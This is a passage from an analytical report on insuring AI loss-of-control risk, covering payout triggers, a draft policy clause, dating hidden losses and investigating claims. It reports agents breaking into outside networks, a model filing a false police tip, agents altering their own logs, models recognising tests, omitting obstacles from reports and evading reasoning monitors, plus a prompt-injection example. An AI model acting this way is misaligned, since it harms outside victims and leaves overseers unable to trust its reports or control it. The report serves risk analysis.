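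Many insurers have avoided defining AI. The National Law Review's *Defining Artificial Intelligence for Cyber and Data Privacy Insurance* (2025) found that few cyber policies mentioned AI, and suggested this was because a list of examples would miss some uses and soon go out of date, while a technical definition could be just as incomplete. Loss-of-control cover can get around much of this problem by naming the systems it insures, as a motor policy names a car.

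*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), written before Trout worked for an AI insurer, defines a "Critical AI Occurrence" as an event that causes, or "easily could have caused", catastrophic losses. The criteria for such an event might include a monetary threshold, specific technical failures, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) and the people or infrastructure affected. Trout wants the law to make frontier developers liable for the resulting harm without proof of fault, up to a cap, and to make them insure that liability.

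Trout does not fix the thresholds or name an official to apply them. The words "easily could have caused" are a harder problem because they cover near misses. A near miss may leave nobody to compensate, even if a regulator has good reason to study it, and deciding how easily it could have been worse means reconstructing something that did not happen. Trout takes the model from nuclear power, where the American rules also refer to what could have happened but use a number to define it.

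### Leaving the decision to an official

In 1966 the US Congress created a legal category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that one has happened, the plant's operator loses several defences, including that it was not careless. An accident must pass both tests in the commission's rules to qualify.

An accident meets the radiation test if anyone outside the site received, or could have received, more than a specified dose, which for the whole body is 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose). It also meets the test if it contaminates at least 100 square metres of property outside the site above set levels.

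The damage test requires any one of the following:

- at least five people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of radiation injury
- one person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million
- at least 50 people suffer $5,000 or more each, and the total reaches $1 million

The Commission has applied these tests to the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In April 1980 it decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. By official estimates, no one living nearby could have received much more than 0.1 rem, far below the 20 rem threshold.

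Insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days, without waiting for that decision, and a later settlement provided $20 million for economic losses. The Commission's finding affected what claimants had to prove in court, but payment did not depend on it. If it had, claimants would have received nothing. The radiation test's precise numbers made the Commission's "no" easy to defend, but the test measured dose, and people had lost money mainly through evacuation and disruption.

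The other American precedent relies much more on an official's discretion. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 shares the cost of terrorist attacks between insurers and the government. The Treasury Secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and no court can review the decision. To be certified, an event must be a violent or dangerous act, committed to coerce the population or influence the government. It must cause damage in the United States, with a few exceptions, and insured property and casualty losses must exceed $5 million.

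No Secretary certified any act in the two decades after the law passed. The closest case was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. President Obama called it an act of terrorism the next day, but the Treasury neither certified it nor formally declined to. The insured property losses were small, so little money depended on certification. After a larger attack, a policy that covered or excluded "certified acts" could leave the insurer and the policyholder waiting for a decision with no fixed deadline.

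The terrorism law would also fit AI badly, because it requires an individual with a purpose. An agent that shut down a power station on its own initiative would probably not qualify, however much damage it did. An AI trigger would work better without any reference to the system's intentions, which even its developer may be unable to establish.

An official finding is most useful to an insurer when the official has a measurement to apply and a deadline. Nuclear regulators can measure radiation in agreed units, using monitors around plants. AI has no equivalent unit, but possible substitutes include the number of outside machines running a system's code and the hours it has kept running since someone ordered it to stop.

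### Courts, measurements and indexes

Insurers can also write a trigger that does not depend on an official. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes three kinds of trigger for catastrophe bonds and suggests one way of combining them. Investors in these bonds lose principal if a stated disaster happens, and that money pays claims. Reti runs a start-up that works on measuring AI risk, and Weil is a law professor.

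| Trigger | When it pays | Speed | Accuracy | Basis risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proven damages | A court awards damages | Usually years | High for losses that someone is legally liable for | Low |
| Parametric | A measured event passes a threshold | Days or weeks | Depends on how well the measurement tracks harm | High |
| Industry-wide index | AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | Months or longer | Reasonable for the industry, poor for one company | High for one company |
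| Hybrid | A measured event puts money in escrow, and a court later releases it | Quick to set money aside, slow to pay | Close to proven damages | Few false payouts, but more missed losses |

Basis risk is the chance that a payout differs from the real loss. Jamaica experienced this in July 2024, when Hurricane Beryl damaged homes and farms across the south of the island. The country had a $150 million catastrophe bond with a parametric trigger based on air pressure in the storm. The pressure did not fall far enough, so the bond paid nothing.

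The triggers can diverge widely. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer, runs for nine days and does $80 million of damage to outsiders. The developer has $50 million of cover.

With a proven-damages trigger, the cover pays in full once a court holds the developer liable, perhaps five years later. With a parametric trigger set at 72 hours after a failed stop order, it pays $50 million within weeks, and would pay the same if the agent had done no damage. But it would pay nothing if engineers had stopped the agent after 70 hours, even with the $80 million already lost.

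With an index trigger, payment depends on total AI-related losses across the industry. If the threshold is $1 billion and those losses come to $400 million that year, the developer gets nothing. Reti and Weil note that an index avoids disputes over which company caused a loss but could weaken each company's incentive to be careful. An index still requires some attribution, because someone has to decide which losses count as AI losses.

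The parametric trigger is the most appealing to victims who need money quickly, but it is also the hardest to write. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI autonomously gaining access to resources above a threshold. A reader commenting on their essay asked what would happen if the resources were in a fund with a human's name on it. The objection is fair, because bank records would show the human as the owner, and the trigger would then depend on the kind of investigation it was supposed to avoid.

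Their hybrid would move the money into escrow when specified technical failures occur, and a third party would hold it until a court confirmed liability. The main benefit is that the money would remain available if the developer went bankrupt during the lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

The hybrid also misses more losses than either trigger alone, because both conditions have to hold. To use invented figures again, if the technical measurement detected 80% of genuine disasters and courts confirmed liability in 75% of those, the hybrid would pay out in only 60% of genuine disasters. Investors who worry about false alarms may accept this. Releasing a small share of the escrow immediately for repairs and containment would help victims.

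### A draft clause

The clause below borrows the marine insurers' clock and the nuclear rules' use of more than one test. It is an illustration, with invented numbers:

> The insurer will pay for loss that the policyholder suffers, or is legally liable for, if a system listed in the schedule:
>
> (a) takes an action outside its written authorisation;
>
> (b) is still acting 24 hours after the policyholder orders it to stop; and
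>
> (c) causes more than $5 million of loss through its unauthorised actions.

The clause combines a parametric condition (24 hours) with a requirement for a real loss. The insurer pays the amount of the loss, up to the limit, so basis risk is low whenever the clause is met. But the clause may not be met when a policyholder most needs the payment. Five cases show where it works and where it doesn't.

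| Case | Listed system? | Outside authorisation? | Still acting after 24 hours? | Loss over $5 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent deletes a database | Yes, if the deployer listed it | Arguable | No | Unlikely |
| A test agent enters a real network | Only if the schedule includes unreleased models | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| A runaway copy does no damage | Yes, if anyone can recognise it | Yes | Yes | No |
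| A human acts for the AI after being persuaded | Yes | Arguable | Possibly | Possibly |
| The operator chooses not to stop it | Yes | Yes | No stop order | Possibly |

The PocketOS agent deleted the database with one command, so there was nothing left to stop. The clause would not pay, because the event would not meet its 24-hour condition. That is reasonable for a loss of this size, which belongs under a better system-failure policy. But the same condition would also defeat a claim against an agent that corrupted a payment network in an hour and did $500 million of damage, because how long an event lasts is a poor guide to its cost. An insurer could waive the condition when losses pass some much higher figure, but it would then be covering very fast, very expensive mistakes as well as loss of control, and would have to charge for both.

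The authorisation condition looks simple for the test agents that entered a real network, since nobody gave them permission to attack Hugging Face. It is less simple for Claude Opus 4.7, which was arguably following its instructions when it attacked the real company with the same name as its target. The authorisation therefore has to identify machines and accounts, not just a company name.

Whether an incident meets the stop condition also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's agents would probably not have lasted 24 hours after an order to stop, but the clock would have run for 11 days if it had started when they first exploited the package store to reach the internet. In either case, the claim would probably fail on the amount of loss, because the companies reported no damage.

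Suppose a model copies itself to rented servers and runs for three months without harming anyone. Most researchers would regard this as a serious loss of control, but the clause pays nothing because there is no loss. The developer might still spend $8 million searching for the copy. Counting that money as a loss would trigger payment and encourage a proper search, but it would also let the policyholder reach the threshold by spending more, so the insurer would need to approve the search budget. A purely parametric policy would avoid this argument, but it would pay for an event that had not yet cost anyone anything.

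An AI agent can cause a loss by persuading a human to act. For example, an agent with permission to send email might persuade an employee to wire $6 million to an outside account. The agent would only have sent messages, which it was allowed to do, and a human would have made the payment. American courts have disagreed over similar facts in computer-fraud insurance claims. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New Orleans sided with the insurer after the oil company Apache paid fraudsters who had emailed it. In 2018, a federal appeals court in New York held that a fake email had directly caused the loss when the software company Medidata wired $4.8 million in response to it.

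A policy could treat a person's act as the system's own if the system induced it with a false statement. An adjuster could check this against the messages. But this rule would not cover an employee who knowingly helped the system. Such help resembles theft or sabotage by staff, which other policies already address, though they may be worded for employees acting for personal gain.

If a company discovers that its trading agent is exceeding its limits, but the managers leave it on because it is making money, the clause does not pay, since they never gave a stop order. This is the right result, because paying would let a company keep the profits from a dangerous system and pass the losses to its insurer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems as a possible route to loss of control, and an insurer would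 have the same reason to exclude losses from those decisions.

A hospital is a harder case. Suppose an agent running its drug supply begins placing unauthorised orders, and switching it off would leave patients without medicine for a day. A careful manager might wait until staff could take over. The clause would penalise that delay, and a manager who knew the policy might give the stop order too early to protect the claim. The insurer could cover the cost of a safe shutdown and allow a reasonable delay, but then someone would have to judge what was reasonable, which is the kind of judgement the clock was meant to avoid.

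### Which words can be made precise

The policy's schedule of systems can identify each original model exactly by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. But a runaway copy that had received even slight further training would have a different hash. The schedule would therefore have to include models "derived from" a listed one, and experts might disagree about whether a particular model qualifies.

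Authorisation can be exact when it specifies which machines an agent may enter, which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. A log can record whether the agent kept to each of these permissions. Authorisation cannot be exact for an instruction such as "fix the bug", because people give such instructions to avoid spelling out every step. A deployer that wants cover may have to give its agent narrower permissions than it would otherwise choose.

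The 24-hour limit is the most precise part of the clause, if the policy also defines "acting", for example as running code or sending network traffic. The policyholder should have to show that the system was still acting, which one log entry from an outside machine could prove. Proving that every copy had stopped would often be impossible, so an insurer should not make the end of the event a condition of payment.

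Even with an exact threshold of $5 million, the parties may disagree about which losses to add together. Trout and colleagues warn about aggregation clauses, which decide whether several losses count as one. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the two planes were one event or two. Claude Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company could be one event because the model and the fault were the same, or four because the runs were separate. If each attack had caused $2 million of loss, they would pass the threshold only if counted as one event. The parties can settle this in advance by stating that losses from the same model and fault within, say, 30 days count as one event.

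That still leaves disputes over derived models, open-ended instructions and reasonable delays. The contract could name a technical expert to decide them within 30 days. The terrorism law sets no such deadline for the Treasury Secretary.

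## Noticing the event and fixing its date

The draft clause measures time from when the policyholder orders a system to stop, which happens only after someone notices that something is wrong. The furniture maker saw the flames and could call the insurer the same day. An AI system could cause damage in one year that nobody finds until a later year, when the policyholder may have a different insurer or none. Every policy therefore needs a rule for assigning a loss to a year, and the rules in use produce very different results when a loss has stayed hidden.

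### Three rules for dating a loss

Under an occurrence form, the policy in force when the harm happened pays, even if the claim arrives decades later. Most American general liability policies work this way. The rule protects customers well, but it leaves insurers exposed to new claims on old policies. Workers who breathed asbestos fibres often fell ill 20 to 40 years later, and courts had to decide when the harm had occurred. In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held liable every insurer that had covered Keene, a maker of asbestos products, at any time between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of disease.

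A claims-made policy covers claims first made against the policyholder while the policy is in force. Technology E&O policies and the liability part of cyber policies usually work this way. Many exclude mistakes made before a set "retroactive date". A policyholder who learns of a problem before anyone makes a claim can often report it as a "circumstance", and any later claim arising from it then falls under the policy in force on the day of the report.

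Under a discovery form, the policy that pays is the one in force when the policyholder discovers the loss. This suits a company's own losses, which may never lead to a claim by an outsider. Crime policies often use this form, as do the first-party sections of many cyber policies.

### A flaw planted in 2027

Suppose a payments company uses a coding agent, and in May 2027 the agent hides a flaw in the company's software. The flaw sends a small part of the money the company holds for its customers to an outside account. (The companies and figures are invented, but Anthropic has published case studies of agents hiding a code change and altering records.) One insurer, Alder, covers the company in 2027, and another, Birch, takes over on 1 January 2028. An engineer finds the flaw in March 2029, and the customers sue in June. By then $9 million is missing: $2 million from 2027, $4 million from 2028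 and $3 million from 2029.

If each kind of policy covered losses of this sort, the $9 million would fall as follows:

| Form | What fixes the date | Date | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | Money leaves the customers' accounts | 2027 to 2029 | Alder $2 million, Birch $7 million |
| Claims-made | The customers sue | June 2029 | Birch $9 million, or nobody if Birch's retroactive date is 1 January 2028 |
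| Discovery | The engineer finds the flaw | March 2029 | Birch $9 million, unless it excludes losses from before 2028 |

Birch could dispute the occurrence result by arguing that the harm happened in May 2027, when the agent corrupted the software. That date would make Alder liable for all $9 million.

The claims-made form can leave the company without cover, because the agent acted before Birch's retroactive date and the customers sued after Alder's policy had ended. The company could have avoided this by persuading Birch to keep Alder's earlier retroactive date. It could also have bought extra time from Alder to report claims, but one extra year would have run out at the end of 2028, three months before the engineer found the flaw.

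The problem is worse if someone half-noticed the event. Suppose a monitoring tool flagged the agent's change in November 2027 and a busy engineer closed the alert. Alder could argue that the company discovered the loss then and reported it 16 months late, while Birch could argue that the company knew about the problem before buying its policy. Standard American crime insurance forms date discovery from when the policyholder learns facts that would make a reasonable person assume a covered loss, even if the amount is still unknown. One alert among thousands probably doesn't meet that standard, though it depends on what was in the alert.

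### Hidden wrongdoing by trusted employees

Employee dishonesty is the closest risk that insurers already cover. Like an AI agent, a dishonest bookkeeper has genuine passwords, does mostly useful work and can hide the damage in the records. Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole about $54 million from the city between 1990 and 2012. A colleague standing in for Crundwell during a long holiday asked the bank for statements and found an account she did not recognise. Outside auditors had missed the theft for years, and Dixon later recovered $40 million, mostly from them.

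Most cases are detected sooner. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and 43% were detected through a tip, usually from another employee. An AI agent may have no colleague close enough to its work to become suspicious. Some banks make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave so that someone else sees the books. A deployer could similarly give an agent's work to a different developer's model periodically, although the second model might overlook the same things.

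If a human had caused the payments company's loss, discovery-form crime policies would handle it fairly well, since the policy in force in March 2029 would pay. But these policies define an employee as a person, so a loss-of-control policy would have to use the same approach with its own terms.

Crime insurance usually stops covering an employee as soon as management learns that the employee has acted dishonestly, even in an earlier job. This standard term makes sense for a bookkeeper, whom the company can dismiss, but it would work badly for an AI model, which may work for thousands of companies at once. Under a similar term, Anthropic's finding in September that Claude Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly could have ended cover for that model at every company using it. A better rule would continue the cover if the company added specified controls within, say, 30 days of learning about the behaviour.

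Crime insurers also tend to reject a claim whose only proof is a stock count that doesn't match the books. A loss-of-control insurer would need a similar rule, because missing money alone is not proof that an AI agent took it, and tracing it can be difficult.

### How late the real cases came to light

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added several less serious cases to the four break-ins the company had already disclosed. In the new cases, Claude models exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on a site's paid data.

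In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up small tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

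Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic called them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called it "unacceptable". The call came 81 days after the tip.

An insurer would want to know how much of those 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed, and how much, if any, passed between noticing and telling the police. A discovery form can allow for late detection, but a policyholder that noticed an event and then delayed similarly in telling its insurer could lose its cover.

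The break-ins took longer to find:

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When Anthropic found it or told the victim | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the other Claude break-ins | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |

A faulty safeguard can go unnoticed for even longer. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous material) had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. A discovery policy would have to specify whether finding such a gap counts as discovering a loss if nobody yet knows whether anyone exploited it.

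Chance played a large part in these discoveries. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) missed the January case. Staff found it only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

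This is reassuring, but four cases is a small sample. If a search catches each serious case with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability *p*⁴. A search that misses 30% of cases would find all four 24% of the time, and one that misses half would do so about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because Anthropic already knew what the four cases looked like when it designed the search.

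Once someone has noticed an event, fixing its date is usually easy, because computers record times to the second. The police site kept the tip, and PyPI keeps a record of every uploaded package. An adjuster should rely on these outside records whenever an agent could have altered its own log, as OpenAI's agents did.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An insurer might hope to rely on a specialist's inspection instead of waiting for chance discoveries. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report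 and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. An insurer can't rely on weak capabilities for long. A warehouse with good sprinklers will probably still have them at the end of the policy year, but a developer may replace a weak model with a much stronger one halfway through. The policy could require the developer to give notice before replacing the model, and cover the new one only after the insurer has reviewed it.

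The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk had there been one. Examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would gather from the published evidence. This should worry an insurer even if the rating is correct, because a year without reported incidents could mean either that nothing happened or that the monitoring missed it. (How much such a report can say about the probability of a loss is a separate matter.)

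METR has since had much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, but it can still remove confidential details. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An insurer could not check METR's conclusions from the published version, so it would need its own access under a confidentiality agreement.

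Even reviewers with better access could not settle every date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Because well-informed reviewers could say only that this was plausible almost four months later, a policy should not use that kind of threshold to decide which year's insurer pays.

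### Models that recognise a test

Inspection is also harder when a model behaves differently under inspection. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model has recognised it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a pair of models released in November, reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from the earlier model at a high reasoning setting, according to the trade news site Forkast.

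When a model recognises a test, its score becomes a weaker guide to the losses that an insurer will eventually pay for, although recognition does not prove that the model behaves worse outside the test. OpenAI's new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes even that as a sign of lost ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be too pessimistic, but an insurer would be unwise to lower a premium because the scores had held steady. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

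The GPT-6.2 card also reports that both new models more often left out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A deployer that depends on its agents' own progress reports may therefore discover a loss late, or never. Records of an agent's actions are a better basis for a claim. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors watching both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

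Testing can also fail because nobody thought of the right test. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of the misbehaviour in the break-ins. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

### What an insurer could require

Keeping logs is the cheapest first step. The insurer could require a timestamped record of every command, file change and payment, stored where the agent cannot alter it. How long the company keeps the record matters as much as what is in it. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left from Anthropic's January incident by August. For the payments company, even a year would have been too short. An insurer that accepts losses discovered three years late should require at least three years of logs. It should also require a stored copy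 of each model version, which investigators would need to test what caused the loss.

Nearly every policy requires the policyholder to report a loss promptly. In most American states, an insurer can reject a late claim under an occurrence policy only if it shows that the delay harmed it. Courts are usually much stricter with claims-made policies that require a report within the policy period, so a few days can decide whether the insurer pays. An AI policy should therefore specify whose knowledge of an event triggers the duty to report. Some liability policies name a small group, such as the chief executive and the general counsel. Engineers are likely to see an agent's misbehaviour first, so the group would have to include whoever runs the monitoring.

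The policy also has to say what a developer must report, since an insurer would not want to receive 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer control that would make sorting them easier. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access, the control blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A developer could send the insurer a monthly count of blocked attempts, but report within 72 hours any action that reached a system outside the company.

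Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, suggest that insurers require regular testing and work with model developers to monitor customers' controls. They also want a structured forensic report before an insurer settles a major claim. They cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the gap means little, but the gap is still a good reason to inspect customers rather than only send them a questionnaire.

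It is less clear who could do the inspecting. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no powers that Anthropic cannot take away. Insurers have the advantage that they can withdraw cover. Boiler insurers have sent engineers to inspect the boilers they cover since the 1860s, and an owner who refuses can lose the insurance. A frontier developer that could easily do without insurance would feel much less pressure to agree.

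Inspectors also need something they know how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that talk of auditing them is premature. An insurer can still check whether the logs are complete, whether the alerts reach a person and whether last year's incidents were all reported, but it should not conclude from a pass on these checks that the model is safe.

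### Why a policyholder may prefer not to look

Finding an incident creates work and expense for the policyholder. It has to notify the insurer, and perhaps a regulator and the victims, who may then sue. It must also disclose the incident when it next applies for cover, and may pay more or be refused. Victims may never notice an incident, as the Claude break-ins showed, so a less scrupulous company that said nothing might reasonably expect it to stay hidden.

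The incentive not to search can be strong. Suppose an agent has done $4 million of damage to outsiders, and the policyholder must pay the first $1 million of any claim (the deductible). There is a 25% chance that the victims will trace the damage themselves. If the policyholder searches, it will find and report the incident, which will cost it $1 million and the insurer $3 million. If it does not search, its expected cost falls to $250,000 and the insurer's to $750,000, because the victims will probably go uncompensated.

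The insurer's interest changes if hidden damage grows. Suppose the loss will reach $20 million before the victims have their 25% chance of tracing it, and the policy's limit is high enough to cover it. Not looking now costs the insurer an expected $4.75 million. The company's expected cost is still only $250,000, because the deductible stays the same however large the loss becomes.

The insurer could waive the deductible for any incident that the policyholder finds and reports promptly. The policyholder would then pay only for the search, and the insurer would pay $4 million, less than the $4.75 million it would otherwise expect to pay. It would also help if the insurer paid for part of the search. A term that lets the insurer presume the worst about any period with missing logs would help too, because the policyholder would no longer gain by deleting them.

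However, an insurer cannot waive a fine or prevent a lawsuit. American aviation deals with part of this problem through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Trout and colleagues propose a similar database of AI incidents, which would be voluntary and anonymised. Companies would still worry that reporting an incident would raise their next premium, so an insurer would have to state in the contract how self-reported incidents will affect the price at renewal.

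## Tracing the loss to a system and a liable party

Once a company has reported an incident, the insurer has to work out which system acted, why it acted and who must pay. Answering one of these questions may not help much with the others. For example, everyone agrees that a Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database, but people can still argue over whether to blame the model, Cursor's software, the token left on the machine or Railway's old interface. A court might then hold someone else liable.

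The type of policy determines how soon the insurer needs to know who is liable. A first-party insurer can pay its customer and then sue whoever caused the loss, which insurers call subrogation. A liability insurer has to know who is liable before it pays damages.

### Inside a claims investigation

In an invented example, a distributor of refrigeration parts uses an AI agent to order stock. A software vendor built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The agent may spend up to $20,000 per order, but one weekend it places 150 orders of $18,000 each for compressors that nobody wanted, a total of $2.7 million. The distributor's insurance policy covers unauthorised acts by its agents but excludes losses from faults in the developer's model.

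The adjuster starts with the account that placed the orders. If three agents and two employees share a password, the supplier's records show only that one of the five was responsible. The adjuster then has to match the time of each order against each agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other software. This would take a few minutes if each agent had its own credentials. The adjuster also needs the exact model version, because the vendor might have switched models on the Friday.

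Investigators next need to find out what the agent read. Trout and colleagues want them to reconstruct the user's instructions, the results each tool returned and the agent's decisions. They note that some of this evidence may lie outside the policyholder's systems. If a supplier's web page contained a hidden instruction to buy compressors, somebody could have removed the instruction by Monday. The log should therefore keep a copy of each page, since the address alone would lead to the edited version.

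The adjuster can then rerun the same prompts on the bare model, and add back the vendor's standing instructions, extra training and reference documents one at a time. A single rerun proves little, because a model's output varies between runs. If the bare model splits orders in 2% of runs, an adjuster who reruns the prompts 50 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it. The model might also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. And the adjuster may be unable to run the model at all, because a deployer that rents access to a model has no copy to preserve. The vendor's contract would have to require the developer to keep retired versions available for as long as claims can arise.

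In principle, specialists could also look inside the model to see how it reached its decision. Trout and colleagues think this is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools for doing this are and developers have trade secrets to protect.

The last thing to examine is the decisions people made. Somebody may have warned that a per-order limit doesn't cap the total. The distributor may have promised in its insurance application that a manager would review large purchases, then let the agent run unsupervised all weekend. Air accident investigators almost always study decisions like these alongside the broken part. An insurer should probably look at them early, because a false statement in the application can decide a claim before anyone reruns the agent's prompts.

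Trout and colleagues acknowledge that few claims will be large enough to justify the whole procedure. This claim might be large enough, but for a $30,000 loss, the policy should avoid terms that depend on why the model acted.

### Excluding faults in the upstream model

Trout and colleagues nevertheless recommend that insurers exclude such faults for now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through a programming interface, so one defect could produce claims from many customers at once. The exclusion is easy to draft, but applying it is difficult even with excellent records. Suppose that the adjuster reruns the weekend's events 100 times in each of four set-ups, and counts the runs in which the agent splits its orders:

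| | Neutral instructions | Vendor's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2 | 40 |
| Another developer's model | 0 | 1 |

The vendor had told the agent never to let stock run out, whatever it took. Replacing those instructions reduces the failures from 40 to 2, which makes the vendor look responsible for 95% of the problem. Replacing the model instead reduces them from 40 to 1, which makes the developer look responsible for nearly 98%. Both calculations are correct because the failure depended on both the instructions and the model.

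The result therefore depends on the policy's wording. If the policy excludes losses "arising out of" a model fault, the insurer has a good case for paying nothing. If it excludes only losses "caused solely by" a model fault, the distributor should win. An insurer could compromise by excluding a loss only when the bare model fails more often than a stated rate under neutral instructions. The 2% in this example might be below that rate, in which case the insurer would pay.

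Without records, the adjuster can't produce the table. Under American law, an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove that it applies, so an insurer with no logs would end up paying for the accumulation it had tried to avoid. It could write a policy that puts the burden of proof on the customer, but then a distributor with poor logs would have cover that rarely pays. Trout and colleagues therefore call the exclusion "effectively unenforceable" unless insurers require detailed logging. Trout's employer benefits from that conclusion because it sells insurance tied to an audit of such controls, but the reasoning holds for any insurer.

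### Stolen weights, open models and groups of agents

Suppose investigators suspect that the software behind an attack, which is running on rented servers, is a stolen copy of a developer's model. If they can seize a server, they can compare its files with the original model. Otherwise they have only the software's behaviour, which is weaker evidence because a rival may have trained a different model to imitate the original's answers.

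Even if the insurer can identify the model, who pays may depend on whether a person stole the weights or the model copied itself out. American courts have long disagreed about whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car must pay when a thief runs someone over. A developer with weak security could likewise argue that the thief alone caused the harm. If the model had copied itself out, the developer would have a much weaker argument because there would be no thief to blame. The insurer might therefore need the logs of the transfer, but these would be on the network that the thief or the model had broken into and could have been altered.

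Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and its developer has no logs of later use and no way to recall a dangerous version. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a template state law that would hold the developer strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or derivative of the model. Victims would have someone to sue even if the person who ran the model had vanished. But an insurer selling one-year policies would struggle with a five-year exposure that neither it nor the developer could reduce after release. The "reasonably foreseeable" test would also bring back some of the argument about fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

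A large number of agents doesn't necessarily make a loss harder to trace. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face break-in at 700, but all of them belonged to OpenAI. Tracing is much harder when agents from different companies react to one another.

A simple case occurred on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program set the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it passed $23 million before someone intervened. It is sensible to undercut a rival slightly, or to charge more and buy the rival's copy if a customer orders, which may have been the competitor's plan. An investigator could reconstruct every step without finding a faulty program.

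Courts have a rule for cases where one of two careless parties caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. Applied to AI agents, that rule would reward companies that keep good logs. It would not help with the textbook, where both programs contributed and neither owner was obviously careless. Trout and colleagues call it an open question how policy wordings treat such losses.

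### NotPetya and the cost of naming an attacker

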